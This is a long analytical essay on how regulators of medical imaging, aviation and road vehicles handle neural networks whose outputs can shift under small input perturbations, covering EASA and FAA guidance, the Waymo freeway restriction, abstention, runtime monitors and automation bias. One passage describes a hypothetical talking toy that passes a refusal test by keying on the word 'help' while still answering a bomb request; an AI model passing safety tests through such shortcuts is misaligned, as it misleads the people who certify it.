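The FDA has not visibly adopted the test that Antun and colleagues offered it in 2020. Manufacturers now report tests similar to one part of it, inserting small details, and Sonic DL's tests also varied the amount of data. GE's summary for True Definition DL, which the FDA (2026) cleared, mentions robustness and the risk of hallucinations, which the 2019 and 2022 summaries do not. But none of these public summaries reports a search for tiny worst-case perturbations, and the draft guidance does not specifically recommend one for image reconstruction.

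Anders Hansen, who led the 2020 study, told *Diagnostic Imaging*, a trade publication, that "we can't afford to have algorithms making mistakes" in critical health decisions, and that even a patient's movement could change the result drastically. The experiments used perturbations found by an algorithm and did not measure how often real movement has this effect, so they support a narrower claim. A better argument for the test is that it can find failures too rare to appear in a study of 54 people and needs no extra patients or radiologists.

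Supporters of reader studies can reply that the worst perturbation may never occur in a hospital, and that a patient is harmed only if a doctor draws the wrong conclusion. A search for perturbations cannot measure whether a doctor would do so. Delfino and colleagues similarly consider tests of a specific task particularly relevant, because doctors order scans to answer specific questions. This is a strong argument for studies like the one on liver tumours, in which readers had to find the tumours and the researchers counted those they missed. It is a much weaker defence of the studies in GE's summaries, which relied mainly on ratings of image quality, since such ratings were higher for the images that hid more tumours.

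The 510(k) comparison between a new device and its predicate would make a stability test easier to apply. A tester could search for the most damaging noise of a given size for each device and compare the harm, so the FDA would not need to set an absolute limit. Each method needs its own search, and the tester needs the actual trained network, since Antun and colleagues warn that different networks can have completely different instabilities. However, an unstable predicate would set a weak standard for every device that follows it.

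A manufacturer could also combine the search with the reader study. Radiologists would diagnose a mix of ordinary reconstructions and ones damaged by noise from the search, and the manufacturer would count their errors. If the radiologists recognised every damaged image as unusable, the instability would mostly cause delays and repeat scans. If they diagnosed disease that was not there, the FDA would have a reason to ask how likely such noise is in a real scanner before clearing the product.

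## How aviation and road-vehicle regulators treat learned models

Aviation authorities start from the consequences of failure, whereas a medical device can reach the US market by being as safe as an older one. The manufacturer works out what would happen if each function of an aircraft were lost or gave a wrong output, and the more severe the effect, the rarer the failure must be. US and European guidance for large aeroplanes uses roughly these figures.

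| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

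Engineers can reach the strictest target with ordinary parts by duplicating them. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, they will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Duplicating software does not help, because two copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish that software fails only once in a billion hours.

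Aviation authorities assign each program a level from A to D, according to the worst failure it could contribute to, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. The level determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the program. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

### Why the usual software checks fail

Many of these objectives concern the link between requirements and code. Suppose one requirement is that the crew must get a warning if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can find the lines of code that compare the altitude with 500 and check whether the wheels are up. The reviewer can also trace code back to the requirements, and a line that serves no requirement is suspicious because it may do something nobody asked for. For the higher levels, tests must also run every line.

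In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain why these checks give an authority little evidence about a neural network. Nobody can identify a requirement in the network's weights, so it can't be traced to them. Test coverage is also of little value, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

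The program that runs the network may be only a short loop of multiplications and additions, which an engineer can trace and test completely. SqueezeNet's loop would pass those tests even while the network mislabelled a peacock as a scorpion.

Developers train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on the aircraft's small processor, which has limited memory. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that this conversion can slightly change the network's behaviour, so tests of the original network do not fully cover the version that flies.

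### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance rather than law. Its central idea is learning assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in the data and training as well as in the program.

The work begins with the operating domain, which EASA asks developers to describe once for the whole system and in more detail for the learned part. For a hypothetical camera system that finds the runway during an approach, the system's domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways, while the network's domain would need ranges for distance, approach angle, height of the sun, runway width and rainfall. Dividing each of these five ranges into four bands gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and 50 images of each would make 51,200. A collection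 of a million images could still contain no narrow, wet runway with the sun low behind it, so the total number of images is poor evidence that the data cover the domain.

Developers must also keep separate data for training, for choosing between models and for the final test. EASA warns that if a model fails the final test and the developers change it, the old test data may no longer be valid and they may need a new, independent set. This makes it harder to pass by retrying until a model happens to succeed.

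EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than it did in development. One formula in the concept paper bounds this gap by

√((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the chosen family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the bound is 23 percentage points, which is useless for an aircraft. Bringing it down to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests a large separate test set as an alternative. By a standard statistical inequality, about 18,000 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one point with 95% confidence. Both methods limit only the average error on inputs like those in the data, so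 an unstable model could satisfy either of them.

The concept paper deals with stability in its own objectives.

| Objective | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11: stability of the training | The data and settings used to train the model | Replaced or mislabelled examples, noise in the data, random starting weights |
| LM-12: stability of the trained model | The input during use | Sensor noise, across the whole operating domain |
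| LM-13: robustness of the trained model | The conditions, including ones outside the domain | Snow, fog, adversarial test cases |

Suppose the developers of the runway camera train ten networks with different random starting weights. All ten estimate the distance to the runway to within 2% on the test images, but on snow-covered runways their estimates differ from one another by 20%. The training is unstable under LM-11, and the developers have learned that their data do not determine what the network should do in snow.

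If all ten networks agreed everywhere, the training would be stable, but each network could still change its estimate sharply when a faint pattern appeared in the image. This could happen if, for instance, every network relied on the same fragile feature. EASA therefore has good reason to ask for evidence that both the training and the trained model are stable.

EASA's LM-12 is close to this question because it concerns small changes in the input. EASA expects tests of "anticipated perturbations" whose size is representative of the operating domain. The applicant sets and documents the acceptable level of stability. Noise from a real camera sensor would fit EASA's description of these perturbations, but random noise misses most of the failures that a search can find.

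EASA's objective LM-13 partly closes the gap. EASA suggests using optimisation tools to search for damaging inputs, as an adversary would, and adding those inputs to the training data. It considers mathematical proof promising for this objective but says current methods are limited to local evaluations. That assessment is too cautious for small networks, since Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks over whole ranges of inputs. It is accurate for networks that process camera images, so for them "the whole operating domain" means a well-chosen set of test cases.

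An applicant who wants to use an approved model at a different airport, for a different task or with different development software has to meet the stability objectives again. An applicant who moves the same model to a new processor does not have to meet LM-12 again, but must check that the conversion has not changed the model's behaviour.

### What EASA will not accept yet

EASA also limits where learned models may be used. It will initially accept a learned component only if no part of it is at level A or B. Components that learn from unlabelled data may be no higher than level D. The model must be frozen when EASA approves it, so it cannot keep learning in flight.

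Manufacturers of conventional equipment can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level because an independent part backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a learned component, which limits how far manufacturers can rely on a backup to use a neural network in a critical function.

The level depends on the network's role as well as its quality. If the runway camera steered an airliner to the ground in thick cloud, a wrong output could be catastrophic, and EASA would not accept the network however well it had performed in tests. An error might have only a minor effect if the same camera just drew a marker for a pilot who could already see the runway. But in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

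### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace chose a low-risk function, at level D, for an early project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The function, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude to a pilot, who decides whether to follow it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power.

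The FAA had no standard for such a network, so it used its issue paper process, in which the agency and an applicant agree on the evidence for one unusual project. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which records how this evidence can satisfy the existing rules and applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet the same safety expectations as conventional software.

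This is an easier case than a camera, partly because the older algorithm can provide an answer for any combination of inputs, so developers can produce as many labelled tests as they like. Under EASA's concept paper, applicants whose networks imitate a more detailed model in this way must also record how accurate that model is. Otherwise, a network could score perfectly on the tests while reproducing the original model's errors.

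Unlike the individual pixel values of a photograph, the inputs also have a physical meaning, which makes instability easier to define. In an invented example, the network recommends 37,000 feet for an aircraft that weighs 70.0 tonnes but 31,000 feet for one that weighs 70.1 tonnes, with everything else the same. An engineer can recognise this as an error without knowing the best altitude, because such a small difference in weight should not change the recommendation so much.

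The low level also matters, because a manufacturer can collect enough failure-free hours to support a failure rate of one in 1,000. Approval of the cruise-level adviser therefore shows that the FAA can accept a network under its existing rules, but it shows little about what the FAA would accept at level A.

### Where the aviation rules stand in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. The AI Act applies its high-risk requirements to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that EASA's rules take those requirements into account, including the robustness requirements in Article 15. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025.

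Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds systems that learn by trial and error and systems that operate with a person present only remotely or not at all.

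An industry standard for developing and checking learned components is also late. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee to work on it in 2019. The document is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

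The first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried whether the standard would be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA was concerned that the draft concentrated on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model.

The FAA's objection is persuasive for stability, because nobody can determine from records of the process whether a network is stable. In meetings with industry, the FAA listed characteristics that an applicant should specify and measure for each trained model. One is sensitivity, the change in output caused by a perturbation of the input. An authority that uses this measure still has to decide whether to consider the average change or the worst-case change.

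The FAA set out its strategy in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which it expects to revise and which contains no detailed certification rules. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA will begin with learned AI, and it favours starting with low-risk functions and working within existing rules wherever they are adequate. A technical report in the US national transportation library, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers research up to September 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

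### Hazards without a fault on the road

Car manufacturers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for electronic failures such as a broken sensor or a program crash. But a car can also brake unnecessarily because its camera system misidentifies the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle, even though every part works as designed.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the term "safety of the intended functionality". Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are dangerous and whether they are known. They then make the known dangerous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones. For example, they might add a radar or prevent the function from operating in heavy rain to make a known scenario safer.

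An unstable network fits this description well, since it computes exactly what its weights specify. A faint pattern that makes it miss a pedestrian would be an unidentified dangerous scenario. Developers who look for such scenarios mainly through driving and simulation could overlook the pattern for the same reason that random tests do. Deliberate attacks fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a manufacturer has to consider the same weakness under both standards.

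ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to both car safety standards. It covers a learned component's safety requirements, training and test data, error analysis and monitoring in use, but leaves manufacturers to justify their own limits for a particular car. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and normally reviews within three years.

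UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles, organises the evidence around a safety case. This is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. A safety case might claim that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and support this with test results for different clothing, distances and lighting. A reviewer would look for situations the argument leaves out, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs or a dirty camera lens.

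Under UL 4600, manufacturers argue that the car is safe rather than meeting a set pass mark for its driving. A manufacturer with an unstable detector could argue that radar would catch what the camera missed, and the reviewer would have to judge whether the two fail independently. The approach helps by making such assumptions visible, but a persuasive argument can still rest on weak evidence. The aviation committee behind ED-324 also drew on UL 4600.

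These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, binding rules come from United Nations vehicle regulations, and an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

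Under this regulation, an active system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance defines "preventable" partly by modelling a skilled driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in that time. If another car cuts in so close that this driver would hit it, the system is not expected to avoid the collision either. The requirements apply to the car's behaviour, whatever kind of software produces it, so the regulation has no separate test for the stability of a neural network.

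The UN's vehicle forum aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of how manufacturers manage safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on vehicles in service.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal authority approves a new model before sale. Some states require permits for driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used its permit power against Waymo, a driverless taxi service, in November 2026.

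The California DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to exclude freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents near San Francisco. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo responded that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

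Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped its freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

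Waymo then recalled its robotaxis, as Chen (2026) reported on 21 November in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. According to Carscoops (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, there were two recalls, one of which had no fix by 30 November. A recall obliges a manufacturer to correct a safety defect. Because Waymo runs its own fleet, it can keep the cars off certain roads until it has a correction, which would be much harder with cars sold to the public.

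None of these reports attributes the incidents to instability. A closed lane is a large and visible change to the road, so the incidents look more like the hazards ISO 21448 describes, in which a car handles an unusual situation badly even though nothing has broken.

The DMV's order narrowed the operating domain of Waymo's driverless cars after failures on the road showed where they performed badly. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. The order also bans driverless testing on the state's freeways, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. This will make it difficult for Waymo to collect evidence that it has corrected the problems, and it will probably have to rely on simulation, closed tracks and cars with a person at the wheel.

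### What 270 million miles can show

According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*).

This is good evidence about average safety on the roads the cars used. The cars drove far enough for injury crashes to be counted rather than predicted, and the result covers the whole car, including its sensors and backups. A laboratory test of one network could not provide this evidence. However, the result depends on which human crash rate is used for comparison, because rates differ between cities and types of road. Waymo also carried out the analysis itself.

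The average is much weaker evidence about rare conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and that one mile in 10,000 passes an active construction closure. Over 270 million miles, humans would have 270 injury crashes, and an 82% reduction would leave about 49. Only 27,000 of those miles would pass a closure. If driverless cars had injury crashes at 50 times the human rate on those miles, they would have one or two extra crashes, and the overall reduction would still be more than 81%.

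The Highway 101 incidents would not have changed the injury figure, because nobody was hurt. Injuries are too few, and are counted too late, to show how the cars handle construction zones. To learn that, the DMV has to count how often the cars pass a construction zone and how often they drive into one.

Even if a type of very severe crash had never happened in 270 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles. Waymo also updated its software over the years in which it recorded those miles, so some of them were driven by versions no longer in use. To use the old miles as evidence that a new version is safe, an authority needs some reason to think that the versions behave alike in the conditions that matter.

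### Control before use and control afterwards

Aviation authorities keep learned models out of critical functions until they know what evidence to accept. US road regulation lets driverless cars carry passengers earlier and depends more on monitoring, permits and recalls. UN rules fall between the two. They require an authority to approve the vehicle first but do not restrict learned software to minor functions.

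The difference makes sense partly because road-vehicle regulators can learn from failures faster than aviation regulators can. Suppose that 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year and that a fault destroys an aircraft once in 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Regulators would still see the fault only about once every three years, and each time an aircraft would be lost. Suppose also that a fleet of driverless taxis covers 5 million miles a week and that a car enters a closed lane once in a million miles. The regulator would have about five incidents to study each week, and most might injure nobody.

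A car can also stop when something is wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A car stopped on a freeway is still a danger, though.

Delaying a learned system does harm if the system is safer than what it replaces. If Waymo's comparison is correct, waiting for proof that its cars could handle every rare condition would have led to more injuries on ordinary streets. EASA recognises that some AI applications can reduce existing aviation risks, and a ban at levels A and B could delay that benefit. But commercial flying is already so safe that a new system has less room to improve safety and more room to reduce it.

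Neither regime deals fully with instability. EASA asks applicants about it directly but lets them choose the perturbations and the acceptable level. Monitoring on the road can detect failures that happen often enough for someone to notice, but it can't warn of a failure that depends on a rare pattern or on an attacker who has not yet tried. It may also miss the cause of a failure. If a car misses a sign because of a faint disturbance in one frame, there may be no evidence of the disturbance unless the car keeps the original camera data. A regulator that relies on monitoring should therefore require operators to keep those data after an incident.

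## Rules for models whose stability cannot be guaranteed

Aviation and road-vehicle regulators disagree about when to allow a learned model into service, but neither has a test that can show a model is stable everywhere. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that approval before sale therefore cannot work for deep learning the way it does for cars and medicines.

### Why a crash test works

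Their argument has five steps:

1. A regulator can test a product only in some of the conditions it will meet.
2. A result in one condition is evidence about another only if a causal theory connects them.
3. Regulators of cars and medicines have such theories, including Newton's laws and the relation between body weight and dose.
4. Deep learning has none. Training finds whatever patterns predict the right answer, and nobody knows which ones a model relies on.
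5. A regulator therefore cannot choose representative tests, and a pass does not show that the model will be safe in use.

Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", a toy that refuses any sentence with "help" in it gets a perfect score. It would still answer a child who types "provide instructions for building a bomb".

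Physical theory makes a pass in a crash test at 50 km/h good evidence about a crash at 30 km/h. A car that stops from speed v over a distance d has an average deceleration of v²/2d. If the front crumples by 60 cm, that is about 16 times gravity at 50 km/h and 6 times at 30 km/h. A real car crumples less in a slower crash, so the difference is smaller, but the force should not be higher at 30 km/h than at 50 km/h.

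The theory does not cover everything. For example, an airbag that inflates only in severe crashes could protect a driver at 50 km/h but stay folded at 25 km/h, and engineers have to test for that separately. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that no theory is complete and ask only that regulators use the best one available.

Medicines are a harder case for the argument because a randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows how. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that biology guides the choice of patients, but they concede that approved drugs have side effects for unknown reasons. Their example of failed regulation is thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. The FDA responded by requiring stricter trials and proof of safety and efficacy. This remedy consisted mostly of better evidence from patients and did not require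 a full theory of birth defects.

The second step is too strong, because test results from a random sample can also support conclusions about later use. If 30,000 representative inputs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, whether or not anyone understands the network. But a tiny change to an image can reverse a network's answer, whereas a drug that is safe for someone who weighs 70 kg is unlikely to poison someone who weighs 71 kg. An attacker can also choose the inputs. The argument rules out claims about every input, but not claims about average performance. A regulator can restrict a manufacturer to the latter and require measures that limit the harm when the model fails.

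### Narrower claims

Stating a model's operating domain turns a general claim, such as "finds runways", into one that a tester can check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses such a domain for a camera system that helps land an aircraft. The domain limits the aircraft's position and angle, and requires clear daylight and a fully visible, marked runway. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set met the position and angle limits, a mismatch that would be easy to miss without a written domain.

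The operating domain helps only if the system can tell when it is outside that domain. Position sensors can check the angle of approach, but the image data contained no record of the weather. A model can also be unstable within its domain, because a faint pattern can change its output on a clear day without breaking any of the domain's conditions.

A manufacturer can also publish the perturbations it tested, with their sizes, the search method and the results. A hospital could then compare them with the noise in its own scanner, and an outside laboratory could repeat the tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, calls for the same transparency about benchmarks as about the models they measure. But publishing the tests does not make a product more stable. Developers can train on the published list, and attackers can look for perturbations it leaves out.

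### Models that decline to answer

A model that abstains gives no answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to someone else. Suppose software sorts 10,000 scans a month and gets 400 (4%) wrong. A new version abstains on 1,000 scans, which radiologists read instead, and gets 180 (2%) of the other 9,000 wrong.

| Radiologists' error rate on declined scans | Their errors | Total errors |
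|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 40 | 220 |
| 10% | 100 | 280 |
| 22% | 220 | 400 |

The declined scans are the hard ones, since the old version made 220 of its 400 errors on them. If radiologists do no better on these scans, the software's advertised accuracy rises from 96% to 98% but patients gain nothing. At five minutes per scan, radiologists also spend 83 hours a month on the declined scans, about half a full-time job. A regulator should therefore ask for the share of cases declined and the errors of the whole process, including those made by people.

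Real systems may decline to decide in far more than 10% of cases. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading* describes a study by Verboom and colleagues that used 41,469 breast X-rays from the Dutch screening programme. The model decided alone only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that cancer detection and recalls for further tests stayed comparable to those of standard double reading, but radiologists still read 61.9% of the examinations. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the study, one of the researchers said "we're not there yet" on sending women home without a radiologist seeing their images.

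A person can still use the AI's findings when deciding the declined cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) compared several arrangements on past mammograms. When the final decision in uncertain cases combined the radiologist's and the AI's findings, the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 83.0% to 88.4%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

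Abstention fails when a model is confident and wrong. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to recognise surgical instruments. When it labelled images "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images from a different kind of surgery with robotic instruments. An attacker can also search for a perturbation that makes the model confident in a wrong answer, so abstention based on the model's own confidence offers little protection against deliberate attacks.

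### What "I don't know" can guarantee

Bastounis and Hansen, who proved several of the limits on stable networks, also studied abstention. Their paper with three co-authors, *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024), examines what an AI must do to never give a wrong answer.

In their example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the task is to make the total treatment time as short as possible. The answer is to use only the faster treatment. A question can state each rate in many equivalent ways, for instance as 1/2 or as a short program that prints the digits 0.5000…

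If each problem comes in one fixed wording, there is a program that always answers correctly. But any program that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. As with the networks that no algorithm can compute, the program has to stop reading digits at some point, and two rates may still look equal by then. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues also prove that no second program can reliably detect these errors. Even if the second program makes random choices, it cannot guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss on every input.

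A program can avoid the errors by leaving some questions unanswered. It reads digits of the rates until one rate is certainly larger, and replies "I don't know" if it reaches a time limit first. With a longer limit it can answer more questions, but no limit is long enough for those with exactly equal rates. The limit is necessary because no program can tell in advance, for every question, whether it will eventually find an answer.

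This guarantee is hard to transfer to a scan classifier. The program can detect when it has proved that one rate is larger, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a collapsed lung that would let a network prove its diagnosis. The errors in the example are also mostly harmless, since two rates that agree to 20 digits give almost the same treatment time. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the ability to abstain as a goal for language models, but does not apply the theorem to them directly because it does not claim that they reason consistently in the required sense. A modest practical lesson for regulators is that tests should penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know", because penalising both equally rewards guessing.

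### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A manufacturer can add a detector that checks each input during use and rejects those unlike the training data. Many detectors rely on the model's confidence or its internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such features exist only to separate the classes the model knows. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and a detector based on its features had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

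Results on medical images are mixed. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans, using unfamiliar images that were fairly similar to the familiar ones. The best detector had an average AUC of 96.1%, but they call this figure potentially misleading because the detector mostly picked up differences in equipment and image style. It did much worse when only the cell type had changed. The next best detector reached 80.7%, and the model's ordinary confidence score reached only 53.2%.

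A developer can get a much better test result by choosing easier images. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector tested on 50 brain scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. The developers left brain CT and damaged MRI scans for future work, although a hospital is more likely to give the software a poor brain scan than a photograph.

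Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway camera: the first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operating domain, the second checked the image for unusual brightness, colour saturation or detail, and the third compared values inside the network with those from correct detections in training. The table gives shares of 2,212 test images, and its last column is calculated from their figures.

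| Monitors | Wrong result accepted | Correct result rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Signs of model error | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors halved the number of wrong results that got through, but only by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut the wrong results to 12.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the camera less. The network was small, and the test counted a detection as wrong unless it overlapped closely with the true runway, so a better system might perform acceptably. Dario and colleagues conclude that current rejection rates are too high for safety-critical use.

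Monitors can also reject too many images when conditions change. With mild artificial noise, the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right about 68% of them. Monitors can also miss adversarial examples, because these look like ordinary images. Dario and colleagues class them as errors on familiar data, which a monitor of brightness and detail is not designed to find.

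### What takes over

When a monitor rejects an input, a fallback has to take over, which can be a simpler system with a narrower job. A scanner could switch to a classical reconstruction from a longer scan, and a car could slow down and stop. The checks that Buscemi and colleagues derive from the AI Act include a human fallback, spare components, manual override, and monitoring for changes in the data.

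A fallback helps only if a signal reliably triggers it when the model fails, and an unstable model that makes a confident error on a normal-looking image will not trigger the switch. The fallback must also work in the conditions that made the model fail, which it may not do if both depend on the same fogged camera. At the rejection rates in the runway test, the fallback would handle two images in five, so it would need to be good enough for routine use.

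### Whether people catch the errors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Stanovsky and colleagues also rely on human oversight for dangerous uses. The evidence on such oversight is not encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

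| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system was simulated, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their ratings, so the figures may not match those in a clinic. Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each group had only 30 readings.

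*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that accuracy in reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI's advice would help on average if it was right more than about 26% of the time. A person and an AI can therefore perform well together overall even though the person is poor at catching the AI's errors.

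Clinicians can follow an AI's wrong advice even after being warned about it or judging the image correctly themselves. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays after being told that the system was unreliable. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists assessed breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still followed the AI's wrong estimate when choosing what to do next.

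Having clinicians judge a case before they see the model's output may help. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a product that shows its warning only after a radiologist has judged an examination unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, so they did not simply follow the software. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The acceptance rate does not show how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

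Oversight works best when the reviewer has independent evidence. A radiologist who reads an X-ray can notice that a model has wrongly labeled it "routine", even if the perturbation that caused the error is invisible. But if a network has removed a lesion while reconstructing the image, the radiologist has nothing to compare the image with.

### Safety cases and recalls

A manufacturer can combine these measures in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 uses for driverless vehicles. The argument often depends on whether two components fail independently. Suppose a car's camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its radar also misses one in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss one pedestrian in a million. If a shared cause such as heavy rain makes the radar miss 5% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both miss one in 20,000, which is 50 times as many.

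A reviewer should ask for data on shared causes of failure. The manufacturer has a strong incentive to find its own safety case convincing, so the regulator should have someone else try to refute it.

Reporting and recall deal with the failures that remain. Software is easier to recall because the manufacturer can update or switch off every copy, but every copy also has the same weakness. Suppose a model reads a million scans a year and instability causes a wrong answer in one of every 10,000. If doctors recognise and report 5% of these errors, the manufacturer receives five reports a year, from hospitals that may have no contact with each other. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that relying on penalties and lawsuits means accepting that some disasters will happen first.

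### Certifying a failure rate

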